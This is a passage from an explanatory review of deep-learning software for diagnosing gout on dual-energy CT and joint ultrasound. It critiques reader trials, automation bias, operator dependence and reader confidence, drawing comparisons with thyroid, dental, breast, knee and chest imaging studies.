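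The trial could not have shown a significant gain in accuracy for either reader alone, however good the program was. Without the program, Reader 1 made five errors and Reader 2 made four. If it had corrected all of them and caused no new ones, the p-values would have been 0.0625 and 0.125. The lack of significance is therefore not evidence that the program fails to help.

*From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* describes a reader study from another field with more cases than the gout trial. Three surgeons each judged skeletal maturity on 50 spine X-rays with and without software. With the software, one junior surgeon improved from 39 correct to 44 (McNemar's test, p = 0.125), and the other improved from 36 to 43 (p = 0.039). If the study used the exact form of the test, those figures imply that the first surgeon corrected six errors and made one new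 error, while the second corrected eight and made one new error. Readers in the gout trial could also have made new errors with the software, but the published totals show only the net result.

Some changes would also occur if a radiologist read the same scan twice. In *The role of dual energy computed tomography*, two radiologists agreed well on DECT, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.873 (1 would be perfect agreement). One person's two readings may agree more closely than two people's, but probably not always. Readers in the Mayo trial did not read the scans twice without software, so it is unknown how often they would have changed their minds without help.

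### What counted as a correct diagnosis

The team used the 2015 classification criteria to decide who had gout. Yoo and colleagues point out that a positive DECT scan supplies half the points these criteria require. The scans the readers interpreted could therefore have helped determine the answers they were marked against.

If a patient fell short of the threshold without imaging, the diagnosis could depend on whether the radiologist who first reported the scan saw urate. A trial reader who later found the same urate would be agreeing with an earlier reading of the same scan, which is weaker confirmation than a microscope result. This overlap tends to inflate the measured sensitivity.

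The basis for the gout diagnosis matters most for the three changed diagnoses. If those patients had crystals in their joint fluid, the program helped a reader recognise gout that another test had confirmed. If their diagnosis depended on the tiny deposits themselves, the program may only have helped the reader agree with a colleague. The paper does not report how many of the 18 patients had a positive fluid test, or how those three were diagnosed.

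Only a sample from the marked spot could confirm whether it was urate. Even a secure diagnosis of gout would not, because a patient can have gout in one joint and a green artefact in another. A reader could therefore mistake the artefact for urate and still diagnose gout correctly.

### The false positives that remained

The two radiologists' 24 readings of scans from patients without gout included five false positives without the program and five with it. Missed cases fell from four to one with the program, so the share of errors that were false positives rose from five of nine to five of six.

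This is unsurprising for a program that marks green spots without assessing whether they are urate. The readers also had few chances to make the mistake where it is most likely, because only three of the 30 scans showed a knee, the joint where all the false positives in Bongartz and colleagues' study occurred.

### Why the trial cannot reveal automation bias

Unchanged specificity might seem to show that the program caused no commission errors. But the same totals can arise in very different ways. Here are two possibilities for Reader 1's 12 scans from patients without gout:

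| | Wrong both times | Wrong only unaided | Wrong only when aided | Specificity, unaided and aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program had no effect | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 of 12 |
| Program corrected two errors and caused two | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 of 12 |

The first possibility is more likely, because the paper reports no changed diagnoses apart from the three improvements. But it does not give the paired answers for each scan, which would rule out the second. It also does not identify which scans contained misleading marks or missed deposits. The voxel scores from the development study do not show how often the output was wrong on the trial's scans or what the readers did when it was.

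In each of the three successes, a reader who had seen no gout changed the answer to yes after the program marked a tiny green spot. If the spot had been lightly calcified cartilage or image noise, the same change would have been a commission error. The team did not report how readers responded to marks on artefacts in patients without gout, so it is unclear whether they could tell real deposits from artefacts.

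The trial also had few readings in which harm could appear. Without the program, the readers correctly ruled out gout in 19 of the 24 readings. Even if the program turned none of those 19 into errors, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of such errors would extend to 18%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 19 readings came from no more than 12 patients.

The results provide only a little more evidence about omission errors. Reader 2 found gout in all 18 affected patients when using the program, so that reader did not miss a diagnosis because of an absent mark. Reader 1 missed one patient. If the reported improvement was the only change in Reader 1's answers, Reader 1 had also missed this patient when working alone, so the program did not cause the error. However, the program may have marked at least one deposit in all 18 patients, in which case the trial did not test what happens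 when it marks none. A yes-or-no diagnosis also would not show whether a reader overlooked a second deposit after finding the first.

### Later research on DECT software

As of December 2026, the Mayo trial appears to be the only published study in which radiologists diagnosed gout on DECT with and without deep-learning software. The evidence table in Ma and colleagues' review includes two other DECT studies, Schmolke and colleagues' test of image reconstruction on syringes of urate and the Jeonbuk program for separating crystal from artefact. Neither measured how assistance changed a clinician's diagnosis. Ma and colleagues conclude that most AI models for gout still lack direct comparisons with physicians, tests in several hospitals and evidence about patients' long-term outcomes. Huang and colleagues' model for single-energy CT has also had no trial with assisted readers.

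A reader trial of the Jeonbuk software would be particularly useful because the software addresses the errors that the Mayo program did not correct. The best networks in *DECTGoutSys* correctly rejected 93.7% of artefact regions. A trial could show whether this reduces readers' false positives and how many more deposits they miss as a result. Ma and colleagues say the software still needs clinical testing and a working interface before doctors can use it.

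## Software for joint ultrasound and its effect on the person scanning

A CT scanner images the whole foot in much the same way whoever operates it, but in joint ultrasound the operator moves a probe by hand and chooses which still images to save. Gout software analyzes those images, so its output depends partly on the operator. In one gout study, radiologists became more accurate with such software, though the patients were probably much like those it was trained on. In a thyroid trial where every operator did their own scanning, software brought no improvement.

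### From a frame to a diagnosis

In *Deep learning-based automated detection and diagnosis of gouty arthritis in ultrasound images*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues at a hospital in Qingdao, China, describe a program that detects gout in ultrasound images of the joint at the base of the big toe. They used 2,401 frames from 260 patients, 149 with gout and 111 without. The program labels each frame as normal or abnormal, then diagnoses gout based on the patient's share of abnormal frames.

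ResNet18, a convolutional neural network, does the labelling. It receives each frame as a grid of brightness values. *Applications of artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal ultrasound* (Dinescu, Stoica and colleagues, 2023) explains the main steps in such a network. Convolutional layers pass small filters over the grid and record where each filter's pattern occurs. Pooling layers shrink the resulting maps, and a final layer converts them into a score for each possible label.

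A ResNet groups its layers into residual blocks. Each block calculates a correction and adds it to whatever came in:

output = input + correction

If changing the input wouldn't help, a block's correction can stay close to zero and the input passes through almost unchanged. This makes networks with many layers easier to train. Xiao and colleagues compared versions with 2, 3, 4 and 6 residual blocks, and the version with 3 performed best.

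That version had an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.904 for single frames. This is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen abnormal frame higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The AUC measures only the ranking, so the number of mistakes still depends on the cutoff score for calling a frame abnormal.

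### The one-third rule

The program diagnoses gout when the share of abnormal frames exceeds 0.328, a threshold the team chose from its training data. For a patient with fewer than 64 frames, this means at least a third must be abnormal, because no possible share lies between 0.328 and one third. The patients had about nine frames each on average, and with nine frames the program diagnoses gout if at least three are abnormal.

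The rule protects against isolated mistakes. Suppose the program wrongly labels 10% of normal frames as abnormal, and these errors are independent. A healthy joint with nine frames would then get three or more false labels only about 5% of the time. But errors in the same joint are unlikely to be independent, because healthy cartilage that produces a bright surface line in one frame may well do so in the next.

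The rule also makes the diagnosis depend on how many normal frames the operator saves. The examples below assume that the program labels every frame correctly:

| Frames saved | Frames showing gout | Share | Program's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.333 | Gout |
| 9 | 2 | 0.222 | No gout |
| 9 | 3 | 0.333 | Gout |
| 10 | 3 | 0.300 | No gout |

In the last two rows, one more image of a normal part of the joint reverses the program's diagnosis. A clinician who had seen three clear double contours would not change their mind because of another normal image. An operator who documents the joint thoroughly could therefore cause the program to miss gout, especially in early disease, when the signs may be confined to a small area.

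Xiao and colleagues report a diagnostic accuracy of 91.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 90.4% to 91.8%. That interval is too narrow for 260 patients. If the program diagnosed each patient once, it diagnosed about 237 correctly, and the interval should run from roughly 87% to 94%. The published interval may measure how much accuracy varied between training runs.

### What the heatmaps show

The Qingdao program also uses a method called Grad-CAM to produce a heatmap for each frame. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score responds to each feature map in a late layer of the network, combines the maps weighted by those responses, and overlays the result on the frame in colour. A reader can then check whether the score came mainly from the cartilage surface or from something irrelevant, such as an artefact.

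The heatmaps matched radiologists' opinions in 2,000 frames, or 83% of the total. The label can still be wrong when the location is right. For example, a heatmap can fall exactly on the cartilage surface when the program has mistaken a normal bright line for a double contour.

In *Follow Sonographers' Visual Scan-path*, Tang, Cao and colleagues compared heatmaps with where sonographers looked. They used 1,127 images of knees, ankles and big-toe joints, 509 showing gout and 618 healthy. An eye tracker below the ultrasound monitor recorded the sonographers' gaze while they labelled the images. The team then trained networks both in the usual way and with a penalty for heatmaps that differed from the gaze recordings. Only the training used the recordings, so the finished program would run without an eye tracker.

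| Network | Accuracy, usual training | Accuracy, gaze training | Match with gaze, usual training | Match with gaze, gaze training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.4% | 90.6% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| DenseNet121 | 82.3% | 89.4% | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| VGG16 | 89.1% | 91.5% | 0.22 | 0.56 |

The match between the heatmaps and the sonographers' gaze is a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. After the usual training, the heatmaps tended to fall on noise, texture and artefacts. VGG16 was the most accurate of the three networks at that stage, but its heatmaps matched the sonographers' gaze least. A network can evidently get most answers right using features that have little to do with crystals. Those features might be absent from another hospital's images, or be as common there in people without gout as in people with it.

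The better match after gaze training is unsurprising because the team trained the networks to produce it. The gain in accuracy is more informative, but for VGG16 it was only 2.4 percentage points, about the size of the variation between repeated runs. The comparison was with healthy joints, so it did not test the harder task of telling gout from CPP disease. Ma and colleagues note that there is still little research on using AI to distinguish gout from other diseases.

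### How 92% accuracy can hide missed tophi

An earlier project shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of missed disease. In *Identification of tophi in ultrasound imaging based on transfer learning*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2023) retrained three networks that had learned to classify everyday photographs. This approach, called transfer learning, reduces the number of medical images needed. All 96 patients had gout, and the networks had to decide whether each frame of the big-toe joint showed a tophus.

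Only 73 of the 375 frames contained a tophus. The published figures imply that the test set had 76 frames, 15 with a tophus and 61 without. The team tested five trained versions of each network, so the average counts below are not whole numbers. The first row shows the results for a program that labels every frame "no tophus".

| | Tophi found (of 15) | Clear frames correct (of 61) | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
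|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no tophus" | 0 | 61 | 0% | 80.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 7.6 | 58.6 | 50.7% | 87.1% |
| ResNet101 | 10.2 | 59.2 | 68.0% | 91.3% |
| VGG19 | 11.2 | 58.6 | 74.7% | 91.8% |

VGG19 missed a quarter of the tophi but reached 91.8% accuracy because four-fifths of the frames had no tophus. InceptionV3 missed about half and still scored 87.1%. VGG19's AUC was 0.967, so it ranked the frames well, and a lower cut-off would probably have found more tophi but also raised more false alarms. A developer could choose the cut-off according to which error does more harm, if there were enough new patients to test it on.

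One rheumatologist took every image on the same machine, cropped it by hand around the joint and decided whether it showed a tophus. The team excluded 15 of the original 111 patients because their images were unclear, then removed nine more frames for the same reason. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that using a single operator and machine limited the variety of images. The results therefore do not show how well the networks would work on a beginner's scans.

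### Radiologists reading with gout software

*Recognition of Gouty Arthritis Using a Deep Learning Radiomics Model* reports a larger study that also tested assisted readers. It divided 714 patients with joint pain into groups of 422 for training, 182 for internal validation and 110 for external validation. Internal validation uses patients set aside from the development data, while external validation uses a separate group, typically from another hospital.

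The software took 107 radiomic measurements of properties such as brightness, shape and texture from each patient's images, and added 2,048 features from a ResNet50 network. That made about five features for every training patient, so some were bound to match the diagnosis by chance. The team selected among them using LASSO regression, which penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero, removing those features from the model.

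Junior and senior radiologists looked for gout with and without the software. They almost certainly read the 182 internal validation cases, because their accuracy percentages correspond exactly to whole numbers of cases out of 182 and do not fit the sizes of the other groups.

| | Unaided | Aided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 151 of 182 (82.97%) | 173 of 182 (95.05%) | 22 |
| Senior | 167 of 182 (91.76%) | 176 of 182 (96.70%) | 9 |

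Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.016 for the senior radiologists and lower for the juniors). With assistance, the remaining difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.375). These results are much stronger evidence of improved accuracy than the three changed diagnoses in the Mayo Clinic's CT trial.

The totals do not show how often the radiologists followed wrong output. If the senior radiologists' p-value of 0.016 came from McNemar's test, their net gain of nine implies about one to three new errors, depending on the version of the test. The software could have caused those errors, but so could ordinary variation between two readings.

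### A surprisingly large gain

The junior radiologists' result is so good that it needs some explanation. The software's AUC in the internal group was 0.894. If gout and other conditions were equally common and the scores in each group formed similar bell curves, this AUC would correspond to an accuracy of about 81%. Suppose also that the software and the junior radiologists made their mistakes independently. The 182 cases would then divide roughly as follows:

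| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided junior right | 122 | 29 |
| Unaided junior wrong | 25 | 6 |

If the juniors kept their answer whenever the software agreed, they would get 122 of those cases right and 6 wrong. To reach the reported 173 correct answers, they would also need to choose correctly in 51 of the 54 cases where they and the software disagreed. Always keeping their own answer would make them right in 29 of those 54 cases, and always accepting the software's would make them right in 25.

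Such good judgement is possible, especially if the software showed a score that helped the juniors recognise its uncertain answers. The software may also have been more accurate than 81%, which could happen if one diagnosis was much more common than the other. Or the juniors may have done better in the aided reading because they were familiar with the cases or had extra time. Analysing the disagreements would help to separate these explanations.

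### Performance in outside patients

The software's AUC fell from 0.952 in the training group to 0.894 in internal validation and 0.725 in external validation. Some fall after training is normal, because a model partly fits quirks of its training patients. The further fall in external validation is more worrying because, under the same assumptions as before, an AUC of 0.725 corresponds to an accuracy of about 66%, well below the 83% that the junior radiologists achieved alone.

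Of 110 outside patients, a junior with 83% accuracy and software with 66% accuracy would disagree on about 44, and the junior would be right in about 31 of those cases. Following the software's advice when they disagreed would usually be a mistake. In the internal group, the two would be right about equally often when they disagreed. The reported benefit may therefore not carry over to the outside patients, and a hospital would need to test the software on its own scans before relying on it.

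Combining images with other information may make a model less sensitive to a change of hospital. Rheum-Live's *Machine Learning Model May Help to Diagnose Gout* (2025) describes a later model by Xiao and colleagues that uses the blood urate level, a deep-learning prediction from the images, and the presence of a tophus, an erosion or a double contour. Its AUC was 0.870 internally and 0.854 at a second institution. The fall may be small partly because a blood test does not depend on who holds the probe.

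This model is less independent of the reader, though, if a person has to identify the ultrasound signs. A clinician who mistakes a normal line for a double contour and enters it as a finding will raise the predicted chance of gout, and might then take the result as support for the finding. The deep-learning prediction may respond to the same line, in which case one misleading feature would count twice.

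### The operator shapes the input

An operator can tilt the probe to check a double contour, which is impossible for a program that receives only one frame. The operator also chooses the side of the joint, the pressure on the skin and the gain, all of which can change the image before the software receives it.

Du, Liu and colleagues, in *Preliminary study on deep learning method in identifying abnormal ultrasound images*, measured how the ultrasound view affected a network's performance. They collected 4,032 frames of the big-toe joint from 351 patients at the same Qingdao hospital. A single ResNet50 network had an AUC of 0.95 for frames from the top of the foot, 0.90 for the inner side and 0.83 for the sole. Training a separate network for each view raised the AUC for the sole only to 0.86.

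Du and colleagues concluded that the method tolerated different views well. But at an AUC of 0.95, the network ranks a normal frame above an abnormal one in 5% of pairs, compared with 17% at 0.83. The sole may be harder to image, or the signs of gout may be less obvious there. Either way, a clinician would have reason to trust the output less for that view.

If the software's output seems wrong during a live scan, the operator can tilt the probe and take another frame, which a radiologist reading a finished CT scan cannot do. The danger is that an operator who suspects gout might keep taking frames until the software labels one abnormal.

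Du and colleagues' single network had a specificity of 88.36%, so it wrongly flagged nearly 12% of normal frames. If errors were independent, five frames of a healthy joint would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. The real figure would be lower because frames of the same joint resemble one another. The Qingdao one-third rule would limit the effect of these false alarms if the operator kept all five frames, but not if they deleted the four that the software had labelled normal.

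### Twenty operators scan the same five patients

The clearest evidence on how operators affect software comes from thyroid ultrasound. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people in Copenhagen to scan the same five patients. The operators were eight final-year medical students and 12 doctors training in ear, nose and throat medicine, three of them junior and nine more experienced. Each patient had a thyroid nodule (a lump in the gland), and one of the five was cancer.

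At each of five stations, an operator had ten minutes to scan the patient and rate the nodule's cancer risk on a standard scale. The operator then froze the frame that seemed to show the nodule best and ran S-Detect, a commercial deep-learning program built into the machine. S-Detect labelled the nodule "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant", and the operator rated it again. The researchers used the ratings and the nodule's size to work out whether each operator would have recommended a biopsy, and compared this decision with the consensus of three experts.

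S-Detect did not improve the operators' biopsy decisions overall, with 69.8% correct before they used it and 69.3% afterwards (p = 0.75). The students' accuracy fell from 74.4% to 67.1% and the junior doctors' rose from 60% to 71.7%, but chance could explain both changes.

S-Detect's own accuracy averaged 71.3% and ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. With one cancer among five patients, a program that always answered "possibly benign" would have scored 80%. The results for each patient show where S-Detect went wrong:

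| Patient | Nodule | Experts advised biopsy | S-Detect correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cancer | Yes | 15% |
| B | Benign | Yes | 90% |
| C | Benign cyst | No | 100% |
| D | Benign | Yes | 100% |
| E | Benign | Yes | 55% |

Patient E received both answers almost equally often, although the nodule and the software were the same each time. Edström and colleagues think the choice of frame best explains such differences. They cite studies of the breast version of S-Detect in which 11.6% to 18.1% of lesions received different diagnoses from two imaging planes.

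The range of 40% to 100% could have arisen by chance, even if no operator was consistently better at using the software. If all 20 operators had the same chance of a correct answer for each patient, equal to the percentages in the table, about one would be expected to score 40% and one or two to score 100%. Two expert assessors judged that the experienced doctors scanned much better than the students, yet S-Detect was no more accurate on the doctors' frames. Differences between individual frames may therefore have mattered more than the operators' general skill.

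### When operators changed their decisions

The operators changed 11 of the 90 biopsy decisions that the researchers could analyse, four from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. By McNemar's test, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 55% of the time, so the trial is not good evidence that S-Detect made decisions worse. The less experienced operators were evidently more willing to revise their answers, as the eight students made seven of the changes, the three junior doctors made three and the nine experienced doctors made one.

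Some of the harmful changes may have followed correct output. Patients B, D and E had benign nodules, but the experts advised a biopsy because the size and appearance of each nodule justified checking for cancer. If S-Detect correctly labelled a nodule "possibly benign", an operator might have dropped a biopsy that the experts considered necessary. Patient B accounted for four of the 11 changes. An error of this kind is not necessarily a commission error, because S-Detect classified the nodule while the operator had to decide whether to biopsy it.

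Gout software could cause the same confusion. If a program correctly reports no double contour in a frame, the operator might wrongly conclude that the patient does not have gout. Pattamapaspong and colleagues found no double contour in more than half of their gout patients.

Five patients and three junior doctors are too few to estimate how S-Detect would perform in an ordinary clinic. The operators also gave their second rating immediately after the first, so they may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. Thyroid nodules differ from crystal deposits, so the percentages cannot be applied to gout. The trial still shows that different operators can get different answers from the same software about the same patient. Gout software that works from single frames has the same weakness, and Ma and colleagues list operator dependence among the obstacles to using it in clinics.

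Reader studies with existing images can miss the effect of a poorly chosen frame. In *Deep learning for the diagnosis of suspicious thyroid nodules*, assistance raised junior radiologists' accuracy from 72.7% to 80.2%. Edström and colleagues point out that earlier tests of S-Detect generally used images taken by experienced operators. When every reader receives the same good image, the study measures only how much the software helps with interpretation.

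### Scoring inflamed joints

Other joint software grades synovitis, which is inflammation of the joint lining. Synovitis occurs in gout, rheumatoid arthritis and osteoarthritis, so finding it does not show that crystals are present. Clinicians usually grade it from 0 to 3 by the thickness of the lining and the blood flow seen on Doppler ultrasound.

In *Vision transformer-based ordinal model for semi-quantitative synovitis grading on musculoskeletal ultrasound*, Liu and Li (2026) tested a grading program with three junior readers. The readers graded stored images unaided and then, four weeks later, with the program's grade and stated confidence. Their accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2%, and their average reading time fell from 21.4 to 15.8 seconds.

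All three readers worked unaided first, so practice or memory may have contributed to the improvement. The program alone was 80.9% accurate in one test group and 77.1% in another, both from the same hospital, and the assisted readers' 78.2% falls between those figures. The readers could have reached a similar score, and saved time, by copying the program. The study gives no separate result for the images that the program graded wrongly.

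Weber, Terslev and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence model compared with multiple human experts*, compared a program called DIANA with up to five rheumatologists who teach ultrasound. The experts and the program independently scored the same images and videos of hand joints. No expert used the program's output, so the study measured agreement, not the effect of assistance. The table gives weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

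| | Program and experts | Each expert and the others |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the joint lining | 0.39 | 0.36 to 0.47 |
| Blood flow | 0.61 | 0.69 to 0.74 |
| Bony outgrowths | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.64 |

The program agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, except on blood flow, where it did slightly worse. Matching the experts' agreement is a low standard for the joint lining, where the program gave the same grade as an expert in only 52% of comparisons, though it was within one grade in 91%. The experts did not train together beforehand to align their scoring, which probably lowered their agreement but also made the test closer to ordinary practice. One of the five experts has a financial interest in the company behind the software, and the first author works there.

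Weber and colleagues argue that such a program could remove variation between readers and hospitals, because it always gives the same score to the same image. That would help in a research trial where a central team scores stored images, but it would not remove the variation that arises during scanning. Experienced sonographers took all the images in the study, and the researchers excluded those of poor quality, so DIANA has not been tested on the range of images that 20 different operators might produce from one joint.

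## What software does to a reader's confidence

Software can make a reader more confident in a diagnosis without making the diagnosis more accurate. In gout this could affect care, because a clinician who feels sure about a green spot may be less likely to ask for a joint fluid sample. The only direct evidence from crystal imaging is two radiologists' ratings in the Mayo DECT trial, so most of what follows comes from studies of teeth, breasts, bones, knees and chests.

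### Certainty, trust and helpfulness

Studies use the word "confidence" for three different things. Certainty is how likely the reader thinks a particular diagnosis is to be right. Trust is the reader's general opinion of the software, and perceived helpfulness is how useful the reader found it.

A radiologist may trust a program in general and still doubt a particular mark, such as one on a green spot in the nail bed. The attending radiologist in the trial by Faghani and colleagues rated the program highly helpful but was no more confident when using it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), only 13% of radiologists thought the software was unlikely to help in clinical practice, although it had not improved their average performance.

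### When certainty rises and accuracy does not

Calibration is how closely a reader's certainty matches how often the reader is right. When a well-calibrated reader is 80% certain, the diagnosis is correct about 80% of the time. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) measures calibration as the gap between average certainty and accuracy.

Suppose a radiologist reads 20 scans for gout and gives each diagnosis a certainty between 50% (a guess) and 100%. Working alone, the radiologist gets 16 right. With software the score is still 16, but average certainty rises from 80% to 86%. That could happen in two ways:

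| | Certainty on the 16 correct scans | Certainty on the 4 wrong scans | Average certainty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 85% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Aided, version A | 87% | 82% | 86% | 80% |
| Aided, version B | 95% | 50% | 86% | 80% |

In both aided versions, average certainty is 6 points too high. In version A, the radiologist feels almost as sure of the mistakes as of the correct diagnoses, so certainty is little help in choosing which scans need a second look. In version B, the mistakes feel like guesses, so the radiologist could send just those four patients for a fluid test.

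*Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found something close to version A in dentistry. Six students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists looked for early decay on 369 tooth surfaces, first alone and then, at least four weeks later, with a program that highlighted suspected decay. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, though the students improved. Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers. The difference in confidence between the two shrank among the students and general dentists but remained clearer among the radiologists.

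With the program, sensitivity for decay also fell from 72% to 64% among the general dentists and from 78% to 70% among the radiologists, closer to the program's own 55%. Both groups raised fewer false alarms. They were more confident in their answers despite missing more decay, but the aided session always came second, so familiarity with the task may explain some of the extra confidence.

Software can also improve calibration. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) measured how much more accurate readers were when confident than when unsure. Averaged over 11 radiologists and the model, that difference rose from 0.155 to 0.333 when each had support from the other.

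Elsewhere, the effect depended on how confident readers were at the start. In *OncoVision* (2025), a mammography study, assistance raised junior radiologists' confidence from 0.75–0.79 to 0.88–0.91, while experts' confidence, which started at about 0.95, hardly changed. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* found no significant change in confidence for either of its two readers.

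### Residents who kept their answer but felt surer

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues asked radiology residents why their confidence changed when they used AI software. BI-RADS is a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and a category of 4 or 5 usually prompts doctors to consider a biopsy. Ten residents with 3 to 12 months' experience in breast imaging assessed 223 breasts without software and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they saw the same images with the software's marks and their own first answers, and could revise both the category and the confidence rating.

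With the software, the residents' average confidence rose from 3.95 to 4.16. Their exact agreement with two experts went from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.40). The software did help them recognise more of the breasts that the experts placed in category 4 or 5 (82.3%, up from 72.0%), with almost no change in false alarms.

The residents changed their confidence in 429 of 2,230 readings, upwards in 372 and downwards in 57. In 325 of the 429, they kept the same BI-RADS category. They gave these reasons for their changes:

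| Reason | Category changed (216 readings) | Only confidence changed (325 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Software highlighted an overlooked finding | 79 | 18 |
| Trusted the software over first judgment | 70 | 271 |
| Other or unclear | 67 | 36 |

Residents therefore cited trust in the software in 83% of the cases where only their confidence changed. The wording of the options may have inflated that figure, because residents had to choose one of the three reasons and none covered software that agreed with them. A resident who kept the same category and felt reassured would probably have chosen trust in the software, even though it had not overruled them.

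Agreement from an accurate second reader is a good reason to feel more confident. But the researchers did not compare the residents' confidence in correct and incorrect readings, so they could not tell whether the reassurance was justified. They also had no group that reread the images without software, and seeing the same images and answers again might have raised confidence by itself.

Residents were most likely to change their minds when they were unsure. They changed the category in 27.0% of readings they had first rated 2 for confidence, compared with 3.6% of those rated 5. The equivalent in gout might be a radiologist who is unsure about a tiny green spot on dual-energy CT.

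### Radiographers given right and wrong feedback

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used software that had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm and hand. They assigned three examinations online to each of 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Participants first judged the images without the software's help, then saw heatmaps of where it had focused, and finally saw its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. That percentage could be badly misleading, as one wrong diagnosis had a confidence of 99.3%.

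| | Accuracy before feedback | Accuracy after all feedback | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, software right | 44.3% | 57.3% | +13.0 |
| Students, software wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| Qualified, software right | 50.5% | 65.2% | +14.7 |
| Qualified, software wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |

Overall, the students gained 4.4 points and the qualified radiographers 7.5, but these averages hid the losses when the software was wrong. Across all participants, the improvement with correct feedback was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the researchers reported no significant change with wrong feedback.

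The students said the software's diagnosis had changed their mind in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for the qualified radiographers. The students' larger loss with wrong feedback is less certain. The percentages in the table give each examination equal weight, but giving each decision equal weight reduces the students' loss to 6.4 points and leaves the qualified radiographers' at about 4.

Some of the gain may not have come from the software. Participants gave their first answers one image at a time but their last answer after seeing every view of the bone, which would make some fractures easier to recognise. Seeing every view should help whether the software was right or wrong, so the difference between those two cases is more reliable than the size of the change in either. Many participants also used phones, which may help explain why their accuracy was so low.

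Trust fell during the study, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers, although not everyone stayed to give a final rating. Students trusted the software slightly more throughout and changed their minds more often.

### Four residents reading knee MRI

The nearest comparison from joint imaging is *Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies* (Vuskov, Hermans and colleagues, 2025). Two first-year and two final-year radiology residents read 50 knee scans, first unaided and then, four weeks later, with a deep-learning model. The model covered 23 conditions, such as torn ligaments and damaged cartilage, but not crystal deposits. In the aided session, the reporting form was pre-filled with the model's yes-or-no results, which the residents could keep or change. A green, yellow or red label showed how reliable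 the model was for each condition.

The first-year residents' accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, while the final-year residents' stayed at 82%. The researchers did not measure confidence, but they did record what happened when the model disagreed with a resident's unaided answer:

| Residents | Model's reliability | Model disagreed | Resident switched to the model's answer | Switches that were correct |
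|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year | Low (red) | 41% | 78% | 50% |
| First-year | Moderate (yellow) | 32% | 80% | 75% |
| First-year | High (green) | 25% | 85% | 71% |
| Final-year | Low (red) | 33% | 52% | 47% |
| Final-year | Moderate (yellow) | 25% | 51% | 61% |
| Final-year | High (green) | 15% | 57% | 61% |

The red label made little difference to the first-year residents, who switched their answers in 78% of disagreements, compared with 85% under a green label. For the conditions labelled red, they changed about a third of all their answers (41% disagreement × 78% switching = 32%). Half of those changes were correct and half were wrong, so their accuracy did not change.

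Some switches were not responses to the model. The first-year residents agreed with each other only slightly better than chance when unaided, so they might have changed many of their answers on a second reading even without the model. Keeping an answer already on the form also took no effort. A gout program that filled in "urate present" before the radiologist looked might have a similar effect.

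### Why good software did not help 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues examined how readers combine software's output with their own judgement. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists used a slider to rate how likely each possible abnormality was to be present. This captured changes in certainty that a yes-or-no answer would miss, such as a move from 55% to 90%. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the software's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

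The software had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its output with a radiologist's judgement would have reached 0.88. In response to the software, the radiologists moved their probabilities about 18% closer to its own, but their average error did not fall, whereas the clinical history reduced it by 4%.

The software's benefits and harms roughly cancelled out. Radiologists did better when it gave a probability close to zero and worse when the probability was mid-range. It helped those who had been unsure and hindered those who had been confident that an abnormality was absent. Someone who combines evidence correctly would not, on average, do worse with more of it, so the radiologists must have been making some kind of mistake.

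### Bayes' rule and counting a green spot twice

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A 20% chance of gout means odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is in people with gout than in people without it. Bongartz and colleagues found green in the joint being examined in 90% of people with gout and 17% of people without, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.17, or 5.3. A patient with a 20% chance of gout before the scan has odds of 0.25, and a green spot raises those odds to 0.25 × 5.3 = 1.32, a probability of 57%.

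Suppose the Mayo program puts a red mark on the same spot. The program marks any green spot, whether or not it is urate, so for a reader who has already seen the spot, the mark has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and the probability should stay at 57%. A reader who treats the mark as independent evidence of equal strength would multiply the odds by 5.3 again, to 7.0, which gives a probability of 88%.

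For two pieces of evidence, the correct calculation is:

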